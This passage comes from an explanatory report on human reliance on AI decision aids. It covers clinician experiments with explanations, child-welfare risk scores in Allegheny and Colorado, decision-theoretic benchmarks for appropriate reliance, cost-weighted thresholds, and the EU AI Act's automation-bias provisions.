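| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations revealed the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 points more accurate with the biased model than clinicians who didn't, and the difference was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. However, the interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate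 benefit remains possible. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions and so had little time to learn what the highlighting meant.

Whether this AI would help a hospital depends on how common biased predictions are there. Let *b* be their share. With explanations, the average change in accuracy is

4.4 × (1 − *b*) − 9.1 × *b*,

which is positive as long as *b* is below about 33%. Without explanations, the limit is about 20%. In the experiment *b* was 50%, so on average the AI lowered accuracy in both groups. Both limits are rough, given the wide intervals.

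The form of an explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those who saw typical X-rays 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

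Because the advice was right in six of eight cases, these figures give average overall scores of about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. A physician who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. The boxes also made physicians agree faster with both right and wrong advice, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they found the advice. The pattern was much the same in the used-car experiment, where lay participants accepted more correct advice but got no better at rejecting mistakes. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

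*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* suggests that an AI's prediction improves accuracy more than adding an explanation does. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a highlighted explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the explanation. The second increase was not significant, and it could be due to another look at the scan, because the explanation always came last.

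Explanations from language models may do better. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and others in which step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to radiologists, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, possibly because they can check the claims in step-by-step reasoning against the image, while a list gives them only alternative diagnoses.

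Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and raised or lowered it in two, depending on the explanation. One of the ten studies involved only two physicians. None tried to establish what level of trust would have been right, so the five increases don't show that explanations made trust more appropriate.

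Two of the ten also looked at decisions. In a study by Gaube and others, marks on X-rays significantly improved the diagnoses of internal and emergency physicians but not those of radiologists. Experiments with novices may therefore overstate how much explanations help specialists. In a study by Naiseh and others, 41 practitioners were more willing to accept chemotherapy recommendations with explanations, but no better at identifying the incorrect ones. The same team had earlier interviewed clinicians and found that some skipped the explanations, while others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

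In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eleven of the planners who schedule nurses' shifts found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. A few never noticed the explanations.

### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

A faulty risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a binary test in real work. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a reported family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flags the highest-risk cases, and staff then need a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or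 too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. They used the corrected scores in place of the ground truth in a binary test, but the cases were real and the staff were doing their ordinary jobs.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

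The evidence about mistaken flags is weaker. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, counted only 41 such cases. If the earlier figure of 57% rests on about as many, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, which is wide enough to include 66%. Staff also seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations seemed to lead to services less often. Neither difference met the researchers' strict standard for significance, but together they are weak evidence that the flag caused some needless investigations. This is compatible with the earlier result, because staff can investigate wrongly flagged families less often than rightly flagged ones and still more often than they would have without a flag.

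A bigger difficulty is that whether the fault occurred depended partly on the case, so families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk for other reasons. Staff may have responded to what the caller told them, without suspecting that the score was wrong. That would make them like a specialist who reads every X-ray without looking at the model's predictions. They did not ignore the tool altogether, though, because their decisions moved closer to its scores after the county introduced it.

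The accident can't show whether explanations help, because the tool gave none. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the screen had listed the tool's inputs, staff might have noticed a zero where a family had a long history. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which still held the correct information. Access to those records probably explains part of the staff's success. This also fits Fok and Weld's account that people use AI well when they can check its answers.

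### Judging reliance when the truth is late, disputed or missing

De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnostic tasks with forecasts, such as predicting whether a child will come to harm. When a doctor checks an X-ray for a broken wrist, the wrist is already either broken or not, and a better scan can settle the question. A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, so even the best possible forecaster will sometimes be wrong.

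The binary test suits forecasts badly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar risk score in Colorado. The highest score, 20, meant a 48% chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A researcher who treated that score as a prediction of removal would find it wrong more often than right, and would conclude that staff who acted on it had overtrusted it. But the lowest score meant a chance of less than 0.5%, so staff had good reason to treat children with the highest and lowest scores differently. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard suits forecasts better, as long as it also accounts for the harm of each kind of mistake. Researchers can test the probabilities separately, by checking whether about 48 of every 100 children with the top score are removed.

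That check takes two years, by which time the tool or its users may have changed. Its result is also open to dispute, because removal is a decision by officials, not a direct measure of harm. The same is true of the Allegheny evidence, since a social worker decides whether a family receives services. If officials are biased against some families, a tool that predicts officials' decisions will look more accurate than it is. One remedy is to measure outcomes with data the agency doesn't control, such as hospital records.

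Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose a loan officer uses a model's advice to decide 100 applications, grants 70 loans and sees 63 repaid. The officer was right on 63 of the loans granted and wrong on 7, but any number of the 30 refusals could be right, so the total number of right decisions is between 63 and 93.

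These gaps completely hide one kind of overtrust. If the officer follows bad advice to lend, the unpaid loan reveals the mistake, but nothing reveals the mistake when the officer follows bad advice to refuse. Fogliato and colleagues had the same problem and examined outcomes only for families that staff had investigated. They could look for needless investigations, but not directly for children whom staff had wrongly passed over.

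The bank could narrow the range by lending to some of the refused applicants at random. If it lent to 10 of the 30 and 4 repaid, the best estimate would be that the officer wrongly refused 12 people and made 81 right decisions in all, although ten loans leave a wide margin of error. To do the same, a child-welfare agency would have to investigate randomly chosen families, which is intrusive and takes staff away from families in greater need. It can more easily randomise which cases come with a score, and compare cases with and without scores on an outcome that researchers can observe for every child.

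### Risk scores in child-protection meetings

Grimon and Mills ran such a trial for 17 months in one large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could look up the risk score for randomly chosen households. The researchers then linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records, which showed injuries whether or not anyone had investigated the family.

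Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). This is far from conclusive, but it is impressive for a tool that staff were free to ignore. The overall share of families investigated did not change.

Staff achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm. They did not investigate more of those with high scores, so the benefit did not come from following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score spared staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the tool could not take into account. A measure of reliance based on how often people move towards the advice would not have captured this benefit.

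The trial compares groups, so it can't show how often staff were right to accept or reject a particular score. Hospital records can't show this either, because an investigation may prevent the injury that a high score predicted, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff with the score did better than either staff without it or the algorithm alone. This would be complementarity, which laboratory experiments have seldom found, and the staff achieved it without any explanation of the scores. The comparison with the algorithm alone is less certain because the algorithm did not decide cases for any group of families, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. A plausible reason for the difference from laboratory results is that participants in experiments usually see much the same information as the AI, whereas the Colorado staff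 knew things the tool did not.

Staff elsewhere in Colorado made much less use of a similar score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County that covered 207 reports, some of which came with a score. The score changed only two decisions. When it agreed with the team's view, staff took it as confirmation and moved on. Staff found middling scores uninformative and usually explained away scores that contradicted them. People in many experiments accept too much wrong advice, but these teams rarely changed a decision because of any advice. The transcripts don't cover what happened to the children, so they can't show whether the teams were right.

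The timing of the score may partly explain why the two counties differ. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. In Douglas County, teams had instructions to reach an assessment first, so they already had a decision to defend when they saw the score. Schemmer and colleagues suspected the same anchoring on an initial decision in their hotel-review experiment. Other differences between the counties could also matter. The two counties illustrate the argument in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) that a successful trial supports only the combination of model, professionals and workflow that it tested.

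Neither tool explained its scores, so the Douglas County staff guessed at the reasons. One team decided that a score was high "probably because of the alcohol". Staff also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them. An accurate explanation could have corrected that belief, but it might also have given staff better arguments for dismissing scores they disliked. Neither study tested which effect would be stronger.

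### Trust over months of use

Evidence about how trust changes with long use is scarce. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured how their behaviour changed. In that study, participants' reported trust fell after the errors, but their reliance fell less. If doctors react the same way, a hospital that surveys them after a bad month with the X-ray model may conclude that they have become wary when they still accept nearly as many of its predictions. None of the six studies formally checked whether people's trust or reliance matched the system's performance. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

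Records from deployed tools cover longer periods, but they show only what staff did, not what they believed. Staff in Allegheny County investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the increase persisted in about 17 months of data. But throughout that time, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged case, which could have kept the rate high even if their trust had fallen. Eiermann and colleagues mention research on other tools whose effects were only short-term.

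With practice, users also learn how a tool tends to behave. The Douglas County teams sometimes guessed the score before looking it up, and they correctly expected families with many earlier reports to score high. Some scores still surprised them, but even without explanations, such knowledge could help staff recognise families a tool is likely to misjudge.

Long use may also weaken the skills people need to catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would have noticed as many wrong scores. The same question applies to a doctor who has never read X-rays without a model. A hospital could investigate it by giving doctors trained before and after the model's arrival the same old X-rays, some of them paired with wrong predictions.

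## How much appropriate trust is enough

A hospital that measures appropriate trust by testing its doctors on old X-rays must still decide whether their score is good enough. Löfström and colleagues point out that none of the fifteen surveys they reviewed gave a threshold. Researchers can therefore show that one explanation method creates more appropriate trust than another, but not that either creates enough.

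For example, doctors might make 72 right decisions in 100 with one explanation of an X-ray model's advice and 77 with another. The second explanation is better, but the doctors would get 80 right if they always followed the model. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, too, even the best group did worse than it would have done by accepting all the advice.

### Figures that researchers have used

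In her 2023 example of six experts judging newspaper classifications, Löfström calls their user precision of 0.61 acceptable because it is above 0.5. She also calls their overall F1 score of 0.73 acceptable, but she doesn't derive the limit for either score.

A threshold of 0.5 has a meaning on her data because half of the predictions were correct, so a user who accepted predictions at random would have had a precision of about 0.5. With the X-ray model, such a user would have a precision of about 0.80. Almost any doctor using that model would pass a threshold of 0.5, because falling below it would require accepting more erroneous predictions than correct ones, although correct ones are four times as common.

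A doctor using the X-ray model can also easily reach an F1 score of 0.73 by accepting 67 of the 100 predictions at random, about 54 of them correct and 13 wrong. That doctor makes only about 60 right decisions, 20 fewer than by accepting every prediction.

Von Felten and colleagues used a different figure in their experiment on colds, influenza and dengue fever. They grouped participants by whether their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were above 0.33, the score expected from somebody who picks one of the three diseases at random. They called those above 0.33 on both measures "collaborative". This cutoff works for describing patterns of behaviour, but it would be a poor pass mark because somebody who tossed a coin between their own answer and the AI's would score about 0.5 on both measures and count as collaborative.

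Researchers would need to agree on a measure of appropriate trust before they could set a common threshold for it. In their 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis still found little agreement on a measure. Of these studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance and 10 relative AI reliance.

### Benchmarks for the X-ray model

Without an agreed threshold, researchers can compare a score with a benchmark, meaning a result that could be achieved another way. The table below gives six benchmarks for two users of the X-ray model. Working alone, one is a doctor who is right 70% of the time and the other is a specialist who is right 90% of the time. The table assumes that their errors are unrelated to the model's and that each is as accurate with children as with adults.

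| Benchmark (right decisions in 100) | Doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| The person alone | 70 | 90 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 80 |
| The better of person and model | 80 | 90 |
| The best decision with the information shown | 84 | 90 |
| Choosing rightly at every disagreement | 94 | 98 |

The figure of 84 depends on what the doctor can see. Suppose that only the patient's age indicates whether the doctor or the model is more likely to be right. As in the earlier example, the model is right for 63 of 70 adults and 17 of 30 children. The doctor and the model disagree about 38 patients. The model is right about 19 of the 24 adults in this group, but only 5 of the 14 children. The doctor does best by following the model for adults and keeping their own first answer for children. That gives 19 + 9 right decisions, plus the 56 cases in which both were right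 from the start, for a total of 84.

Knowing the patient's age does not help the specialist. The specialist is exactly as accurate as the model with adults and much more accurate with children, so the specialist can do no better than to ignore the model.

The right benchmark depends on the decision at hand. A hospital considering whether to buy the model should compare how its doctors do with and without it. If they go from 70 right decisions to 75, patients benefit. A hospital that already has the model and is deciding whether doctors should be free to overrule it should compare those 75 with the 80 they would get right by always following it. For a specialist who is right more often than the model, that second benchmark is too low.

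A standard that requires a person using the model to do as well as the better of the two alone avoids both mistakes. Doing better than either alone is called complementarity. Experiments have seldom found it, and the specialist cannot achieve it with the information on this screen. Requiring complementarity everywhere would judge the specialist a failure because of a shortcoming of the screen. It is even less reasonable to require the right choice at every disagreement, because that would take knowledge nobody could have had at the time.

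### The best decision with the information shown

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate this benchmark and use it to diagnose what went wrong. The benchmark is the result a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve after seeing the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases of that kind and chooses the more likely one. The baseline is the result of choosing either the person or the AI and using that one's answer in every case. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI can add, which is four right decisions for the doctor and none for the specialist.

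An explanation can help real people get closer to this benchmark but can't raise it. The explanation comes from the case and the model, so a rational decision-maker who fully understood both would learn nothing from it.

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, because it can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

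Their solution is to separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's recommendation, and they calculate the best result that anyone could get by following the AI exactly as often as this person did. Then

reliance loss = best possible result − best possible result at the person's own rate

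discrimination loss = best possible result at the person's own rate − the person's actual result.

The doctor from the earlier example switched to the model's answer in 25 of 38 disagreements, 18 times correctly and 7 times wrongly, and made 81 right decisions. The ideal number of switches is 24. With 25 switches, the best choice is to follow the model for all 24 adults and one child, which gives about 83.7 right decisions. The doctor therefore lost about 0.3 right decisions by switching once too often and 2.7 by switching for the wrong patients. The table compares this doctor with three others who are also right 70% of the time alone.

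| What the doctor does when the model disagrees | Times followed (of 38) | Right decisions | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches as in the example | 25 | 81 | 83.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Tosses a coin | 19 | 75 | 81.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Always switches | 38 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Never switches | 0 | 70 | 70 | 14 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the AI, which is four decisions in this example. The doctor then has a reliance loss of 7% and a discrimination loss of 68%. Advising the doctor to raise or lower their trust in the model would hardly help, but an explanation that showed which patients the model tends to get wrong could help much more.

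The two losses need to be interpreted together. Doctors who always switch have no discrimination loss, but only because they never choose which cases to switch on. They might be unable to tell the model's errors from its correct predictions.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues, from which they used the law-school questions. People who saw the AI's answers to these questions achieved complementarity but remained far below the best possible result. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations for such tasks should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail instead of trying to adjust their overall trust.

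In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little from people's own answers, so participants had almost no chance of achieving complementarity, whatever explanation they saw. The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who first predicted alone and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. In the new analysis, people who first predicted alone had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

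The framework's weak point is that researchers have to estimate the best possible result, and the estimate depends on how finely they group cases. If they group X-rays only by the patient's age, the best possible result is 84. If they treat every X-ray as unique, they in effect assume that a rational decision-maker could have known the right answer to each, and the best possible result rises to 94. The doctor with 81 right decisions has achieved a quarter of the possible gain over the baseline by the first estimate, but only a fourteenth by the second. Guo and colleagues recognise the problem and describe the ungrouped estimate as an upper limit and the grouped one as a lower limit. They used the upper limit for their main results and report that their conclusions also held with the lower limit.

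### How costs set the limit

The benchmarks so far count every wrong decision equally, but a missed fracture is usually worse than a needless cast. That difference affects how sure a doctor should be before accepting a prediction.

Let *p* be the chance that a prediction is correct. Following an erroneous prediction costs *F*, and rejecting a correct one costs *R*. Assume for now that rejecting an erroneous prediction costs nothing, and neither does following a correct one. The expected cost of following the prediction is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *pR*. The doctor should follow it only when

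(1 − *p*)*F* < *pR*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 0.5. If the model predicts "no fracture", and sending a patient home with a broken wrist is nine times as bad as a needless cast, *F* is 9 and *R* is 1, so the limit is 0.9. If the model's "no fracture" predictions are right 80% of the time, the doctor shouldn't accept one unless something about the X-ray makes it more likely than usual to be correct.

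When the model predicts "fracture", following a wrong prediction means a needless cast and rejecting a correct one means a missed fracture, so the limit is 0.1. The same doctor should therefore be very reluctant to accept a prediction of "no fracture" and very ready to accept a prediction of "fracture", so no single level of trust in the model would be right for both.

The assumption that rejecting an error costs nothing is often false. A doctor who rejects a prediction may order another scan, and a person who rejects "hazel" as the name of a leaf still doesn't know what the leaf is. If rejecting an erroneous prediction costs *E*, the limit becomes

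(*F* − *E*) / (*F* − *E* + *R*).

If *F* is 9, *R* is 1 and *E* is 5, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.8, because rejecting an error prevents less harm.

The costs of mistakes also determine whether a user's results are good enough. Suppose that all 100 of the model's predictions are "no fracture" and 80 are correct. Four doctors judge them. One is the selective doctor from the binary test, who accepted 66 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Another is the doctor with a lower threshold, who accepted 76 of the correct predictions and 9 of the wrong ones. The table shows the total cost of each doctor's mistakes.

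| Doctor | Right decisions | Both mistakes cost 1 | Following an error costs 9 | Rejecting a correct prediction costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 82 | 18 | 50 | 130 |
| Selective, lower threshold | 87 | 13 | 85 | 45 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 80 | 720 |

The best strategy is different under each set of penalties. When the penalty for following a wrong prediction is 9, the doctor with the lower threshold is right most often but does slightly worse than a hospital that put all 100 wrists in a cast. When the penalty for rejecting a correct prediction is 9, as it might be if the treatment were a dangerous operation, neither selective doctor does better than accepting every prediction.

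This suggests that, as a minimum standard, a doctor's judgement of the predictions should lead to less total harm than either accepting all of them or rejecting all of them. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a prediction are equally harmful, and the model is usually right, the doctor has to do better than accepting everything. If the harms differ, the baseline to beat may be rejecting everything.

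Löfström suggests handling unequal mistakes with the F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall and therefore to undertrust. However, the 2 in F2 is a convention, and the score still leaves out correctly rejected errors. Deriving a limit from the consequences of each mistake is more direct, but somebody has to say how much worse one mistake is than the other, and a patient, a doctor and a hospital's insurer may well disagree about that.

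### Why scores from different tasks are hard to compare

Even if wrongly accepting a prediction is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the same behaviour can greatly improve decisions with one model and worsen them with another. The selective doctor accepts 82.5% of correct predictions and 20% of erroneous ones. With models that are right in 50%, 80% and 95% of cases, the doctor would make about 81, 82 and 82 right decisions out of 100. A pass mark of 80 would approve all three results, although compared with accepting every prediction, the doctor would make about 31 more right decisions with the first model, 2 more with the second and 13 fewer with the third.

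The experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows that scores can also differ widely when the share of errors is the same. The researchers trained one version of the diagnostic tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases from the training data, so that the tool suggested dengue too often. The two versions were right in 81.9% and 73.2% of test cases. But the researchers showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, which kept the accuracy they saw at 50%. These were the average scores:

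| Training data | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Unbalanced | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The same 46 people used both versions, so differences in skill can't explain the result. With the unbalanced version, they hardly ever switched to correct advice. Twenty of them scored above 0.33 on both measures with the balanced version, and none did with the unbalanced one. A hospital that set a threshold of 0.5 on both measures would have approved the average result with one version and rejected it with the other, even though users saw the same accuracy in both.

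Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the tool's bias and then rejected even its good advice. The instructions may have contributed, because they described dengue as very rare in Europe, which gave participants a sensible reason to doubt a suggestion of dengue. When the patient did have dengue, the measures counted that doubt as a mistake.

Raees and Papangelis argue that the same measures may not suit tasks that differ in complexity or stakes. They suggest testing whether the measures give similar results when similar people do different tasks.

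### Common threshold, separate limits or differences only

A common threshold is attractive mainly because it would be hard to manipulate. Löfström and colleagues complain that researchers currently decide for themselves when a result is good enough. A researcher who can choose the threshold after seeing the results can always set it low enough to pass. A hospital comparing products would also find a single standard much easier to use than a separate argument from each manufacturer.

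A fixed score is a bad standard because the same score can mean very different things. A better one would be the share of the possible improvement that people achieve. On the scale from Guo and colleagues, the better of person and AI scores 0 and the best possible decision scores 1, so the doctor with 81 right decisions scores 0.25. Zero means the same thing in every task, so requiring a score above zero would be a sensible common standard for claims of complementarity. That requirement would still be a poor condition for using a system at all, because the scale is undefined for the specialist, who has no possible improvement to achieve, and a doctor who improves from 70 to 79 with the model's help scores below zero.

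Setting a separate limit for each use avoids these problems. The hospital could decide how much weight to give missed fractures and needless casts, calculate the test result it needs, and test its own doctors on its own mix of patients. But an organisation that has already paid for a system may choose weights that justify it. Publishing the limit before the test would reduce this risk, as would letting patients or an independent body help set the weights. Testing every use separately is also expensive, and a small clinic may see too few errors to get a reliable result.

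Some researchers may prefer to report only differences between explanations, because controlled experiments measure differences best and reporting them requires no judgement about how harmful errors are or what is acceptable. A difference is enough for a designer choosing between two explanations for the same model. A hospital deciding whether to use either also needs to know the actual results, because a five-point improvement may start from a result that was already good or end at one that is still worse than having no model.

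The choice is easier if researchers publish the counts behind their scores: how many correct and erroneous predictions people accepted and rejected, and people's first decisions where available. A hospital can then take somebody else's experiment and weigh each kind of error by how serious it would be in its own work. It can't do this with only a summary score such as F1. Setting a limit for each use and reporting counts in a common form therefore keeps most of the advantages of a common threshold, while still treating a missed fracture as more serious than an overpriced car.

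### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance without setting a limit on it. Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as amended up to July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the risk of trusting the output too much or accepting it without thought.

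Article 14 sets no maximum rate of accepted errors and no minimum test score, and it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which is closer to separate limits than to a common threshold. The only number in the article is for biometric identification, for instance by face, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

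These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

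Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty of awareness will be easy to enforce. A court usually examines one or a few decisions, but showing that somebody relies too much on a system normally takes evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no standard test for automation bias that a court could use, so they expect courts to depend on experts, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs that staff weren't paying attention. The Act also places the duty on providers, although the organisations that use a system control some causes of over-reliance, such as a heavy workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these organisations should share the duty.

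They also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Staff might ignore the notice, much as an instruction to stay sceptical made no clear difference in the image-sorting experiment with mock AI advice. It might also make staff so wary that they reject correct output. The Act names only over-reliance, so in terms of the cost rule it covers *F* but not *R*. Providers therefore have a reason to prefer excessive wariness to over-reliance, even though it would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

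Even with a numerical limit, people would still need to use judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's limit. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the person overseeing the system might reasonably decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law wouldn't settle the matter with this percentage either, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. Without a way to tell whether the system's output was right, we can't tell whether accepting it was over-reliance.

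Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act, which were still in preparation when they wrote, should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The most thorough approach would be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive to require for all high-risk systems. They propose a checklist of known causes and remedies instead. An organisation could complete such a checklist without measuring how many errors its staff accept.
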